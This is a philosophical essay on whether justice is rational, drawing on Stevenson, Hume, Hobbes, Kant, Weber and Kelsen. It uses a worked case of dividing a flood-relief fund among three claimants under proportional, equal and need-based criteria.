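# Whether justice is rational or irrational, and what follows for automated judgement about fairness

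## The question, the terms and a worked case

Justice, on the classical definition, is giving each person what is due to them, whether in institutions, punishment or the distribution of goods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice* takes this wording from the *Institutes* of Justinian, a sixth-century codification of Roman law. Fairness is narrower, and means justice in sharing benefits, burdens or treatment among particular people. Few philosophers doubt that reason can test beliefs about what happened or the choice of means to an end. But philosophers have disagreed for centuries about whether reason can also test the values those means serve, and a sense of justice seems to consist of such values. If two people agree on every fact of a case and still disagree about what is just, is one of them irrational? The answer also affects how far people can delegate judgements of fairness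 to computers, since a program with every fact right might still have to get its values from elsewhere.

The American philosopher Charles Stevenson described such a case in 1948. A union wants higher wages and a company opposes them. The two sides may disagree in belief, for example about the cost of living or the company's earnings. They also disagree in attitude, since one is for the rise and the other against it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson*, he held that the ethical issue would remain unresolved if the two sides agreed on all the facts but kept their opposed aims, and would be over if they came to share an aim, even with some facts still in doubt. He had already concluded in *Ethics and Language* (1944) that some ethical disputes may have no rational resolution, and Yale had denied him tenure, apparently for that reason. His example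 shows that the dispute was about more than facts, but it does not settle whether justice is rational, because one side could still be making some other kind of mistake.

### What "rational" can mean

Whether there is such a mistake depends on what "rational" covers. Epistemic rationality is fit between beliefs and evidence. Instrumental rationality is fit between an agent's beliefs, aims and actions, which means choosing what one believes will best serve one's aims. An agent can have one without the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes a driver who wants to reach Memphis, wrongly believes that a certain highway leads there, and stays on it. His belief is false, but his intentions fit it perfectly. The philosopher John Broome gave the opposite case of a hotel guest who is irrational even though all his beliefs are true. The guest wants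 to live and knows that the building is on fire and that the open window is the only way out, but he sits singing on the windowsill until the flames reach him.

Coherence is freedom from contradiction among an agent's preferences. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea is incoherent, because those preferences form a cycle. In *Structural Rationality*, Kiesewetter and Worsnip extend the idea to beliefs and intentions, and point out that people can recognise incoherence without agreeing on anything else. Their example is a man who believes that all taxes are illegitimate and also that income taxes are legitimate. A left-liberal thinks the second belief is sound and an anarcho-capitalist thinks the first is, but they can agree that he should not hold both.

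None of the standards so far applies to the aims themselves. A final value is something valued for its own sake, not as a means to something else. A friend's welfare may well be a final value, but money is not one for most people, who want it for what it buys. Final value differs slightly from intrinsic value, which a thing has through its internal properties. *A Distinction in Value* (1999) credits Christine Korsgaard, Shelly Kagan and John O'Neill with the claim that some final values are not intrinsic. For example, one might treasure a letter for its own sake because of who wrote it. Substantive rationality is the disputed further standard by which final values could be rational or irrational. Kiesewetter and Worsnip use the term more widely, for any correct response to reasons, including evidence, but the dispute about justice concerns only the part that applies to final values.

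The encyclopedia's article on instrumental rationality illustrates the dispute with a madman whose strongest desire is to start a nuclear war and who knows that pressing a button will do it. His intention to press the button coheres with everything else in his mind. He ought to press it if reasons for action come from desires, but if they come from what is independently valuable, he presumably ought not to, despite that coherence.

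Instrumentalism is the view that practical rationality consists only of instrumental rationality (plus coherence) and sets no final values. People usually trace it to David Hume, though scholars dispute whether he held it. Way (2012), in *Rationality, instrumental*, explains that the view is controversial because it implies that being moral is not always rational. For an instrumentalist, a final value is non-rational, meaning that it is neither rational nor irrational, just as a person's blood group is neither.

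Instrumentalism is different from value relativism, though the two are easily confused. Value relativism is the view that value judgements hold only relative to a person, group or assumed norm, whereas instrumentalism is a view about what makes a person irrational. One can consistently believe that cruelty is wrong for everybody, everywhere, and that a cruel man who pursues his aims efficiently is wicked without being irrational. On a crude version of relativism, someone who calls meat-eating wrong merely reports her own disapproval, and someone who calls it permissible reports that he doesn't disapprove. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) gives the standard objection that both reports can be true, so a plain case of disagreement turns out not to be one. It also describes several relativist attempts to escape this objection.

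### Three things "values are fixed" can mean

Calling values fixed can mean that reason cannot assess them, that someone takes them as given when making a particular decision, or that they do not change. None of these claims entails another.

Taking values as given is a feature of a calculation. The essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* sets out a simple one. A man wants his sister, who has pneumonia, to live. He assigns utility 1 to her living and 0 to her dying, and believes that she will live with probability 0.9 if he gives her penicillin and 0.3 if he does not. The expected utility of an action *a* is the sum, over all outcomes *o*, of utility times probability:

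EU(*a*) = Σ U(*o*) × P(*o* | *a*)

Penicillin scores 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.9 and doing nothing scores 0.3, so he gives the penicillin. If he had believed the reverse about the drug, the scores would have swapped and he would have done nothing, even with the utilities still at 1 and 0. The instrumental value of penicillin therefore depends on his beliefs. The value of his sister's life is an input, and nothing in the formula shows where it came from.

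An input that the calculation takes as given can still be criticised. Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024), in *Practical Reason*, describe philosophers who would "launder" desires before the calculation starts, by discarding those that rest on false beliefs or even those that are objectionable in themselves. The calculation then takes the remaining desires as given, although on this view reason has already assessed them. An agent can also take her values as given for today's decision while knowing that they will change. In one version of the theory that Wallace and Kiesewetter discuss, a rational agent counts all the desires she expects to have over her life, including future ones that differ from those she has now.

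Suppose next that reason cannot assess final values. They could still change, through grief or parenthood or a long illness, but the change would be neither rational nor irrational. People could also decline to take them as given. Wallace and Kiesewetter note that many aims are vague, and that people must work out what they want before they can calculate anything. For example, someone may want to be loyal to her friends but have no clear idea what that demands. If reason could not assess values, she could still spend a week working this out, but there would be no standard for judging whether she had done it well.

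Finally, the permanence of a value is little evidence that it is exempt from criticism. A man may believe all his life that the Earth is flat, and his belief is still open to criticism. If values are exempt, it must be for some reason other than their stability. A judge whose view of punishment has not changed in forty years may also have reconsidered it in every case and reached the same conclusion each time.

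### Twelve thousand to divide among three

A flood has damaged the homes of Ana, Ben and Cleo, and donors have put 12,000 into a fund to compensate them. Ana lost 12,000, Ben 8,000 and Cleo 4,000. Ana has large savings, Ben has few and Cleo has none. Nobody caused the flood, so there is no wrongdoer who would owe them repair regardless of how the fund is best divided. The donors promised no method of division, so none of the three can appeal to an expectation. Three arbitrators with nothing to gain study the same file and believe the same things about it.

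Each uses a different fairness criterion, a rule for what makes a share or a treatment fair.

| | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 12,000 | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| Savings | large | few | none |
| Share in proportion to loss | 6,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| Equal share | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Share with the neediest covered first | 0 | 8,000 | 4,000 |

The losses add up to 24,000, so the proportional arbitrator pays half of each. The one who favours equality gives each person a third of the money. The one who favours need covers Cleo's loss in full, then Ben's, which leaves nothing for Ana.

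All three rules satisfy formal justice, the requirement to treat like cases alike. If a fourth claimant had the same loss and savings as Ben, each rule would pay both the same amount. But formal justice does not determine which similarities count, and the arbitrators disagree about whether the relevant one is in losses, in savings, or merely in being a claimant.

An arbitrator can go wrong in ways that have nothing to do with the criterion. Suppose Ben's receipts for 8,000 are in the file and the proportional arbitrator enters his loss as 2,000. The total falls to 18,000, the fund now seems to cover two thirds of every loss, and the shares come out at 8,000 for Ana, 1,333 for Ben and 2,667 for Cleo. Ben gets a third of what the arbitrator's own rule should have given him. The same slip would change the need-based shares to 6,000, 2,000 and 4,000, and would leave the equal shares untouched.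 The error is irrational because it goes against the evidence; a false belief need not be irrational. Kiesewetter and Worsnip discuss Broome's case of a woman who eats fish without any way of knowing that it contains salmonella; she has made no mistake of reason. If a competent surveyor had reported the 2,000 and nothing in the file had cast doubt on it, the arbitrator would be wrong without being irrational.

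A mismatch of means and aim is a different fault. An arbitrator wants to cover the greatest need but pays 4,000 to each claimant. This covers Cleo's need but leaves Ben 4,000 short, while Ana receives the same amount and could have managed without it. If the arbitrator can see this and still pays equally, she is in the position of the guest on the windowsill. She can repair the fault by moving Ana's money to Ben or by giving up the aim of covering need, but instrumental rationality gives her no basis for choosing between them.

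Judgements about fairness can also be incoherent. An arbitrator awards shares in proportion to loss, and Ana, who lost the most, gets the most. A clerk then returns the same file with only the names of Ana and Cleo swapped. This time the arbitrator rejects proportion and pays by need, so the person with the largest loss, now called Cleo, gets nothing because she has large savings. If the arbitrator also holds that names are irrelevant, her verdicts contradict that belief. She could remove the contradiction by admitting that she favours Ana. Such open partiality would breach formal justice, but whether it is also *irrational* is no longer a question about coherence.

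Philosophers explain these faults in different ways. Wallace and Kiesewetter report that most followers of Hume and of Kant accept requirements of coherence, while a minority, including Joseph Raz and Niko Kolodny, deny that rationality requires an agent to match means to ends as such. The minority sees coherence as a by-product of responding correctly to reasons. Both sides would still fault the arbitrator, but for different reasons.

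Even after she has corrected her figures, matched her payments to her aim and stopped attending to names, she still has to choose a criterion. She cannot defend proportion by saying that it is just, because that is the point at issue. Heller (1987) argues in *Beyond Justice* that anyone who rejects a norm as unjust and proposes another must appeal to some value other than justice to avoid circular reasoning. That value might be respect for what people had built up if she chooses proportion, the equal standing of the claimants if she chooses equality, or the relief of hardship if she chooses need. This seems right, but the question then becomes whether reason can rank those values.

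After announcing their criteria, the arbitrators can seek reflective equilibrium by adjusting their general principles and their judgements about cases until the two fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* calls this the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. The proportional arbitrator might imagine that Ana lost a second yacht and Cleo her only stove, find that she cannot accept the result her principle gives, and amend it to count only losses of necessities. The others can test and amend their own principles in the same way. They may converge, but the method does not guarantee it, since each starts from her own judgements.

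Whether real people would still disagree under such good conditions is partly an empirical question. Defenders of objective moral truth suspect that most moral disputes come from hidden differences over fact, self-interest, prejudice or lack of reflection. The best-known attempt to find an exception, described in the encyclopedia's article on moral disagreement, starts from research by Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett, which found that violent responses to insult are more accepted in the American South. John Doris, Alexandra Plakias and Stephen Stich argue that ignorance of facts does not plausibly explain the regional difference, so the difference might survive ideal reflection. They are right to argue this tentatively, because Cohen and Nisbett did not study people who had been through a long and competent search for reflective equilibrium. This difficulty does not arise in the fund example,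 because its arbitrators are stipulated to share the same facts and have no stake, and we can suppose them to be as reflective as we like.

Whether one of the arbitrators must then be irrational has three possible answers. The first is that reason requires justice, so someone who fully understands the case and still prefers an unjust division has made a mistake of reason. The second is that justice is contrary to reason, so anyone who insists on it is holding to an ideal that conflicts with reason. The third is that justice is non-rational, so we can use reason to check each arbitrator's figures, payments and consistency, but not to judge any of their criteria rational or irrational.

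## Reason and justice in Hobbes, Hume and Kant

The view that reason requires justice goes back at least to Plato. In Book IV of the *Republic* he divides the soul into reason, spirit and appetite, and calls a person just when each part does its own work and reason rules the other two. On this account, an unjust person's reason has lost control. Mattey, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, traces to the same book the idea that reason and passion compete in the mind and that reason should win. Aristotle observed in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that people deliberate about means and not about ends. A doctor, for example, deliberates about how to heal, not about whether to. Aristotle still thought ends were open to criticism, since he held that virtue makes a person's ends the right ones. The later dispute is largely about whether practical reasoning is only deliberation about means, in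 which case it cannot supply the ends.

### Hobbes's reply to the Foole

Thomas Hobbes defended justice without claiming that reason determines our ends. Chapter 15 of his *Leviathan* (1651; in modern spelling as Standard Ebooks' *Of Other Laws of Nature*) defines injustice as the failure to perform a covenant and calls everything else just. A covenant is an agreement in which one side trusts the other to do its part later. Hobbes thinks people have no grounds to trust each other where no power can punish those who break covenants, so there is no justice or injustice until a state exists. Keeping covenants looks much narrower than giving people their due, but Hobbes connects the two by arguing that nothing is anybody's "own" until covenants and a state have made it so.

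Hobbes then introduces an opponent, the Foole, who claims that there is no such thing as justice. Springborg (2010), in *Hobbes's Fool the Insipiens, and the Tyrant-King*, points out that the line paraphrases a psalm in which the fool denies God. The Foole admits that people make covenants, and that "injustice" is a fair name for breaking one. But he argues that each person must look after his own preservation and contentment, and that the most reasonable actions are those that best serve the agent's ends. He therefore asks why injustice should not accord with reason when it serves those ends. His best case is a prize so large that the winner no longer needs to fear what others say or do, as when an heir kills his reigning father and takes the crown.

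Hobbes calls this reasoning false, but he leaves its premise about reason alone. His reply runs roughly as follows:

1. The question concerns only covenants that the other party has already performed, or that some power can enforce. Other promises do not bind.
2. We should judge an action by what the agent could foresee. If it tended to destroy him, a lucky accident does not make it reasonable.
3. In a condition of war nobody can survive by his own strength. Everyone needs confederates.
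4. A man who breaks his covenant thereby declares that he thinks it reasonable to deceive those who help him.
5. People who see this will not admit him to their society or keep him in it, except by mistake.
6. He cannot reasonably count on their mistakes for his safety.
7. So the breach is contrary to reason, because it endangers his own preservation.

Hobbes does not calculate, but one can restate the argument as a comparison of expected gain and cost. A breach pays when

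G > p × L

where G is the gain from breaking the covenant, p is the probability that others find out, and L is what the breaker loses if they cast him out. Hobbes thinks that an outcast perishes, so L is enormous. If L is a thousand times G, a breach pays only when p is below one in a thousand, and a prudent person would seldom trust odds like that. Rebellion does no better. Hobbes says that a rebel cannot reasonably expect to win, and that if he does win he has taught others to try the same thing.

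Now let p be zero. A man holds money for a friend, who dies abroad without having told anyone or left a record, and the heirs suspect nothing. The expected loss from keeping the money is zero, so any gain makes the breach worthwhile. Step 4 also fails, because a man who breaks a covenant in secret declares nothing to anyone. Step 6 fails too, because he can foresee the heirs' ignorance and reasonably rely on it. Hobbes does not quite address this case. The Foole mentions a breach that cannot hurt the breaker, but his example is winning the kingdom of heaven by unjust violence. Hobbes dismisses it as frivolous, arguing that only keeping covenants could lead there.

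A defender of Hobbes might say that nobody can know that p is zero, and that small risks accumulate. If each breach carries a 1 per cent chance of discovery, a man who commits a hundred will be caught at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. This is a good argument against a policy of cheating whenever it looks safe, but it does not apply to someone who breaks a single covenant in his life and is right about the risk. Hobbes also holds that the laws of nature bind in conscience, and he admires the rare person who scorns to profit from fraud. By those standards the man with the money is plainly unjust. But Hobbes justifies the laws of nature by saying that they keep us alive, and this breach threatens nobody's life. Later writers tried to solve this problem with theories of bargaining.

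Hobbes therefore makes justice rational only as a means. He says that "good" and "evil" are names for our appetites and aversions, which differ between people and change within one person, and that moral philosophy is possible because everyone can agree that peace is good. He also says that punishment must aim at some future good, and that retaliation without such an aim is contrary to reason because an end always lies in the future. Anyone who wants wrongdoers to suffer simply because they deserve it would then be irrational. This is hard to justify on Hobbes's own terms, because the suffering is still in the future when the avenger plans it, and if "good" names whatever a person has an appetite for, that suffering may well be the avenger's end. His further argument, that revenge leads to war, is easier to defend.

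### Hume on reason and passion

David Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) contains the best-known argument for limiting reason to the choice of means. In the section *Of the influencing motives of the will*, Hume sets out to prove that reason alone never moves anyone to act and that it cannot oppose a passion, by which he means any desire or emotion. He divides reasoning into two sorts. Demonstration deals with relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, and affects conduct only by helping us to judge causes and effects. A merchant adds up an account because he wants to know what sum will pay his debt. Reasoning from experience shows us causes and effects, but they do not move us if we are indifferent to both. Someone who learns that a lever opens a gate has a motive to pull it only if he wants to get through. The impulse to act comes from the prospect of pleasure or pain, and reasoning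 only directs it.

Hume argues that only a contrary impulse can hold back a desire, and that anything able to supply such an impulse could also cause an action by itself. Reason cannot cause an action by itself, so it cannot hold back a desire either. What people describe as reason overcoming passion must therefore be one passion overcoming another. Hume concludes that "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". He suggests that people mistake calm passions, such as benevolence and the love of life, for reason because both operate without much disturbance.

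He adds an argument that does not depend on motivation. A belief represents something and so can be false. A passion, according to Hume, represents nothing, any more than being thirsty or more than five feet tall does, and so it cannot contradict the truth. He concludes that we can call a passion unreasonable in only two cases:

- It rests on a false supposition, such as the existence of something that does not exist.
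- The person acts on it by choosing means insufficient for the end, through a mistake about causes and effects.

Even then, strictly speaking, the judgement is unreasonable, not the passion. A man who longs for a fruit because he thinks it delicious stops wanting it when he learns that it is not. Where there is no such mistake, reason gives no grounds for justifying or condemning the passion. Hume therefore holds that it would not be contrary to reason for him to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratch on his finger, or to choose his own ruin to spare a stranger slight uneasiness.

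This list of faults is even shorter than the instrumentalist's. Both cases involve a false judgement, and the hotel guest who sits singing on the windowsill has made none, so neither covers him. Hume even allows a person to prefer what he acknowledges to be his lesser good. This is one reason scholars doubt that he was an instrumentalist.

Hume's claim that passions represent nothing is the weakest part of his argument. Unlike thirst, anger is usually directed at somebody for something. Hume could reply that an emotion may be about something without being true or false, and his argument about motivation would still hold. But anger about an injury can at least be out of proportion to it, and much of what people call a sense of justice consists of reactions like this.

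In *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason* Hume uses these results against moral rationalists such as Samuel Clarke. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, rationalists of the period, including Hobbes "in some moods", held that moral principles are requirements of reason. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume* summarizes Hume's main argument: moral distinctions can influence what people do, reason alone cannot, and so moral distinctions do not come from reason alone. It follows that an unjust act can deserve blame without being unreasonable. Hume admits that an opponent could avoid the argument's conclusion by holding that reason alone can influence action, as Kant later did.

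Hume also argues from examples. A sapling grows from an oak's acorn until it overtops and kills the parent tree. Like a parricide, the sapling destroys the parent it owes its existence to, yet nobody blames it. Hume thinks that if reason only compares relations, it cannot find the difference. The obvious objection is that the parricide chose to kill, but Hume answers that a choice is merely a different cause of the same relation. This answer is rather hasty, because "intentionally killed by his own child" describes a relation that no tree has to another.

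Hume knew that ordinary argument seems to favour the rationalists, and he puts their case himself in his second *Enquiry* (1751), reprinted as Lumen Learning's *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*. People often reason about whether an action was just, though they do not reason about whether someone is beautiful. A prisoner on trial first denies the facts and then argues that the acts, even if real, were justified. Since the understanding decides the first point, the rationalists conclude that it should also decide the second.

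Hume, in *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to the same book, answers that we cannot make a moral judgement until we know the circumstances. For example, we cannot tell whether a killer is a criminal until we know whether the dead man attacked first. Once we know all the circumstances, we have nothing left to discover by reasoning, and the approval or blame that follows is a feeling. Oedipus did not know that Laius was his father when he killed him, whereas Nero knew that Agrippina was his mother when he had her killed, but lacked the right sentiment. This account fits the trial quite well, although it assumes that working out which principle applies to known facts is never itself a discovery, which a rationalist would deny.

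### Justice as a convention

Justice is a difficult case for Hume because a just act may do no good to anyone. In *Justice, whether a natural or artificial virtue?*, he asks what motive he has to repay a loan. "Because it is honest" is circular, he argues, since an act gets its virtue from its motive, so some motive other than regard for honesty must come first. Self-interest cannot be that motive, because it causes injustice when unrestrained. Concern for the public cannot be the motive either, because if the loan is secret and the lender needs it repaid secretly, the public has no stake in repayment, but the duty remains. Kindness to the lender fails too, since he may be an enemy, or a miser with no use for the money. Hume concludes that the sense of justice comes from education and human conventions.

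Hume, in *Of the origin of justice and property*, describes how such a convention could arise. Possessions are scarce, and other people can take and use them without loss. Most people care first for themselves, then for relations and friends, and only weakly for strangers. Each can see that he will do better by leaving others' goods alone, provided that they leave his. Nobody has to promise anything. Two men in a boat pull their oars together by convention, and languages and money develop gradually in much the same way. If goods were as plentiful as air, or if everyone cared for strangers as for himself, the rules would be useless and nobody would have thought of them. Hume counts this against the rationalists, because an eternal truth about relations between ideas should not depend on how plentiful goods are.

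Hume argues that the benefit of justice comes from the whole scheme of rules, not from each act. Returning a great fortune to a miser or a seditious bigot is just, but the public loses by it. People first keep the rules out of self-interest. They come to approve of the rules morally through sympathy, because they share the uneasiness of those harmed by injustice even when it does not affect them directly.

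For Hume, the sense of justice is non-rational in origin but not irrational, and a good deal of reasoning goes into its rules. People had to reason to see that unrestrained greed defeats itself, and he credits the remedy to judgement and understanding. But reasoning could not give them the concern for their own and the public's interest that made the discovery matter. The rules of justice are artificial, Hume says, but "they are not arbitrary", and we may even call them laws of nature, because the need for them is so obvious that an inventive species was bound to think of them. They mainly protect what people already possess, and do not settle how to divide something that none of the claimants yet owns, such as the money in the flood fund.

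*Hume on the Artificial Virtues* (2014) defends this account but reports that some readers find it inconsistent, or at least disingenuous. One might worry about the secret loan because, if interest explains the convention, it is unclear what motive remains to repay when a particular repayment serves no interest.

### The sensible knave

The same worry returns in the *Conclusion* of the second *Enquiry*, where Hume imagines a "sensible knave". The knave agrees that society needs rules of property but believes that a particular fraud would add a good deal to his fortune without noticeably harming it. He thinks that honesty may be the best policy in general, but that the wisest person keeps the general rule and takes advantage of the exceptions. The rowers in the boat do not have this option, because if one stops pulling, the boat turns and both suffer at once. In a large nation, one fraud may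 have no visible effect. The common interest that explains why the rules exist therefore does not give each person an interest in keeping them every time.

Hume admits that if a man thinks this reasoning needs an answer, it will be hard to find one that satisfies him. Instead, he describes honest people. They feel an antipathy to treachery that no profit can outweigh, and they value peace of mind and a good opinion of themselves. They also often see knaves who meant to cheat in moderation meet a temptation too large to resist and lose their reputation. Hume adds that even successful knaves have given up the enjoyment of their own character for "worthless toys and gewgaws".

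Only the point about temptation could trouble a knave who lacks these feelings. Like Hobbes's warning, it is prudential and does not apply to a cheat who really is careful. Hume in effect concedes what Hobbes had tried to disprove, that injustice can be consistent with reason, because a knave whose beliefs are true and whose means are sufficient is not unreasonable in either of Hume's two senses.

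The knave is still vicious. Hume says that when a man calls someone his enemy, he speaks for himself, but when he calls someone vicious, he takes up a point of view that he expects others to share. From that point of view, almost everyone will condemn the knave. Hume's theory never required that the knave be persuaded to be just, so the concession does little to weaken it. The concession would be a much more serious problem for anyone who thinks that reason requires justice.

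### Kant and the false promise

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant argued that a moral law must hold for all rational beings and so cannot depend on human feelings. People experience the law as an "ought" because their inclinations can pull against it. Kant wrote that a perfectly good will would follow the same law without an "ought" (*Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals*, an older translation of the book).

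Kant calls commands of reason imperatives. Lumen Learning's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* defines an imperative as hypothetical if the action is good only as a means to something else, and categorical if the action is good in itself. "Repay your debts if you want to borrow again" is hypothetical, so someone with no wish to borrow can ignore it. "Repay your debts" is categorical if it holds regardless of what a person wants. Hobbes's laws of nature are hypothetical by this definition because they are means to staying alive, even though nearly everyone shares that aim.

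Kant's test applies to maxims, the principles on which people act. One should act only on a maxim that one can at the same time will as a universal law. In the *Groundwork*, Kant applies this test to a man whose maxim is to borrow money whenever he believes himself in need, and to promise repayment though he knows he will never make it. Kant grants that this might suit the man's whole future welfare, but asks whether it is right. To answer, the man must imagine that everyone who believes himself in need acts on the maxim, as if by a law of nature. Nobody would then believe such promises. The man therefore wills that he get money by a promise, and also wills a world in which nobody can get money that way. Kant concludes that the maxim contradicts itself as a universal law.

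Kant's test is whether a maxim could hold as a universal law, not whether one false promise will destroy public trust. The result doesn't depend on anyone finding out, so the test can handle the case that defeated Hobbes's reply. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Kant discusses a man who holds a deposit whose owner has died without leaving any record of it. The maxim of denying every deposit that nobody can prove still fails, because if it were a universal law, nobody would make deposits.

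Hegel used this kind of example to argue that the test is empty. He says in the *Philosophy of Right* (1821) that a world without property contains no contradiction. Theft contradicts something only if we have already assumed that there should be property, and a consistency test cannot establish that assumption. Likewise, a world without promises or deposits might be inconvenient, but it is consistent.

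Kantians reply that the borrower supplies the assumption himself. He contradicts himself by wanting to use a promise while willing a law under which promises of that kind would not work. Nobody claims that a world without promises is itself contradictory. The reply seems to me right as far as promising goes.

A related objection is that people can tailor their maxims to pass the test. A borrower might adopt the maxim of promising falsely only when he has his own exact name and the date is the ninth of March. Hardly anyone would ever act on it, so trust would apparently survive. One reply is that lenders in the imagined world would know the law too, and would refuse that man's promise on that day. Another is that a maxim has to state his actual reasons, and the name and date are not among them, since he would make the same promise on the tenth. The test also seems to forbid some innocent acts.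 Someone who shops early to avoid the crowds could not do so if everybody did the same, yet he does nothing wrong. Kantians have to explain why his maxim is innocent, perhaps by describing it as a plan to shop whenever the shop is quiet, but such repairs can look chosen to give the answer already wanted.

The universal law test does catch people who depend on a rule while exempting themselves from it, such as Hume's knave. It helps much less in choosing between rules that everyone could follow. Each arbitrator of the flood fund could will their own criterion as a law for all such funds without contradiction, so the test is nearly as empty as Hegel thought when applied to fairness criteria. Kant has other formulas, including the requirement to treat people as ends and never merely as means, and modern Kantians have built further arguments on them.

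### Two people who agree on the facts

Hobbes separates questions of fact from questions of right, and holds that people who cannot settle a question of right must submit it to an arbitrator who has nothing to gain from the result. Refusing is irrational because the alternative is to fight. The arbitrator must treat both sides equally, but Hobbes describes the work as "defining what is just", so the decision settles the matter without finding a mistake in either person's reasoning.

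If two people said they agreed on the facts but disagreed about what was just, Hume would first doubt that they did agree on the facts. The effects of property rules are complicated, and he says it often takes very accurate reasoning to judge them. He would also want to know whether both people had set aside their private interests. If they had, and still disagreed, the difference would lie in what they felt, and neither would be unreasonable. A man can explain that he exercises for his health, and that he wants health because sickness is painful, but he cannot give a reason for hating pain. Two people's reasons might end in different feelings. Hume expected this to be uncommon in morals because he believed the feeling of humanity is the same in everyone, which is a psychological claim that could turn out to be false.

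Kant holds that two people whose judgements contradict each other cannot both be right, since the moral law is the same for every rational being. If one of them relies on a principle he could not will as a universal law, he is in conflict with his own reason, however well he knows the facts. But if both principles pass this test, it gives no ground for calling either person irrational, and a Kantian who thinks one of them is wrong needs another argument to show which.

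## Justice as an irrational ideal: Weber, Kelsen and Ross

In many pairs of rival principles, both pass Kant's test, so calling either one irrational requires a further argument. In the first half of the twentieth century, several European scholars came to think that nobody would find such an argument. The German sociologist Max Weber held that no science could settle a conflict between ultimate values. The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen called absolute justice an irrational ideal, and the Danish jurist Alf Ross compared appealing to justice with banging on a table. The meaning of "irrational" matters here, because Weber could call an action irrational without meaning that anyone had made a mistake.

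### Weber on values, science and law

In *Economy and Society* (1922), Weber calls an action instrumentally rational when the agent pursues ends he has weighed, using expectations about how things and people will behave. He calls it value-rational when the agent does it because he consciously believes it is valuable for its own sake, whatever its prospects of success. A shopkeeper who returns a customer's forgotten change to keep his business is acting instrumentally. If she would also return it on the day she closes the shop for good, because the money is his, her action is value-rational.

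Weber distinguished value-rational action from habit and from outbursts of emotion, because the agent has worked out what she is committed to and acts on it consistently. But he added that it is always irrational from the instrumental standpoint, and more so the more absolute the value, because someone unconditionally devoted to a value pays less attention to consequences. Suppose a judge refuses to convict an innocent man although she expects a riot. Someone who counts only results could call her refusal irrational in Weber's sense, even though the judge has not misjudged the risk of a riot. If never convicting the innocent is one of her final values, she has also chosen the right means to it.

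In his lecture "Science as a Vocation" (1917), Weber argued that ultimate values conflict irreconcilably and that science cannot choose between them. The German word for science, *Wissenschaft*, covers philosophy and history as well as physics, so his claim applies to those fields too. He thought science could still establish which means will achieve an end, what else those means will bring about, whether two aims are compatible, and which basic principle a person's practical position rests on.

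In another essay of 1917, Weber applied this to justice. He asked whether justice requires giving much to people who achieve much or demanding much from people who are able to achieve much. He also asked whether the gifted should get better opportunities, or whether society should stop them from benefiting from an unearned advantage. Weber thought that ethics could not settle such questions from its own premises. He was surely right that measuring talent will not settle them, but he relied mostly on the reader's sense that the two sides are evenly matched, and did not work through the arguments for each answer to show that they fail.

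Weber made a related distinction in his sociology of law. He called a legal decision irrational when it does not come from general rules, as when a court consults an oracle or a judge goes by his feelings about the individual case. Decisions under general rules are rational. Their rationality is substantive if the rules come from outside the law, for example from ethics, religion or policy. It is formal if the court considers only general features that the law specifies in advance, such as whether a document bears a signature. "Substantive rationality" refers to the source of a court's rules and does not imply that final values can be rational. Formal rationality lets people predict what courts will do, but Weber thought it would inevitably collide with demands for substantive justice. For example, a court that upholds every signed contract will also uphold one in which a hungry man signed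 away a year's wages.

### Kelsen's argument

Kelsen worked through the rival answers in "What Is Justice?", his 1952 farewell lecture at the University of California, which he later made the first chapter of a book with the same title. He begins with the idea that a just social order would make everybody happy. He argues that no order can do this, because one person's happiness often excludes another's. If two men love the same woman, or both want to command the same army, no law can satisfy them both. Jeremy Bentham's principle of the greatest happiness of the greatest number does not avoid the difficulty. Camacho-Castro (2016) explains in *Sobre el concepto de justicia según Hans Kelsen* that, for Kelsen, somebody must still decide which interests deserve protection and in what order.

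Kelsen concludes that questions of justice arise only where interests conflict, or where people cannot realise two values at once and somebody has to rank them. May a prisoner in a concentration camp, with no hope of escape, kill himself? A person who ranks life above everything will say no, and a person who ranks freedom higher may say yes. Should a doctor tell a patient that his illness is incurable, or spare him the fear? People who disagree may know the same facts. Kelsen holds that feeling and will, not reason, decide such cases, and that the judgement is valid only for the person who makes it.

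Kelsen adds that wide agreement on a value proves nothing, since most people once agreed that the sun goes round the earth. This is true, but the comparison is awkward for him. Those people were mistaken about a fact, and his whole argument is that reason can find no such fact about the ranking of values.

People nevertheless want to justify what they do. According to Camacho-Castro, Kelsen thinks that reason can justify an action as a means to an end, because experience can test whether the means works. To satisfy their conscience, however, people need an absolute justification, which covers the end as well, and human reason cannot supply one. Studies might show, for example, that a punishment deters theft, but not that less theft is worth the suffering. Sendín Mateos (2019), in *La concepción kelseniana de los juicios de valor*, traces this to the gap Kelsen saw between "is" and "ought",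 which means that no statement about what ought to happen follows from statements about what does happen. Kelsen used the gap to argue against theories of natural law, which derive norms from human nature or the nature of things. He also pointed out that defenders of these theories had used such derivations to justify both autocracy and democracy.

### What the old formulas leave open

Kelsen argues that philosophers' formulas for justice only seem to rank values for us, because nobody can apply them without having ranked the values already. "To each his own" is useless until we know what is each person's own, and in practice that has to come from law or custom. The communist formula, "from each according to his abilities, to each according to his needs", works only once some authority has decided which abilities and needs to recognise.

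Hardly anyone wants to be punished, so a judge who followed the golden rule, treating others as he would like them to treat him, could never punish anybody, even for breaking the rule. One can amend the rule to avoid this, but only by assuming some view of how people should behave. Kelsen thinks Kant's categorical imperative has the same fault, and that Kant just took its content from the morality of his time.

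Aristotle described a virtue as the mean between two vices, and justice as the mean between doing and suffering injustice. Kelsen says a moralist can find the virtue only if he already knows the vices, just as a geometer needs the two ends of a line to find its middle, and Aristotle took the vices from the morality and law around him. The description of justice is even worse, because the injustice one man does is the same injustice another suffers, and we need to know what injustice is to recognise either.

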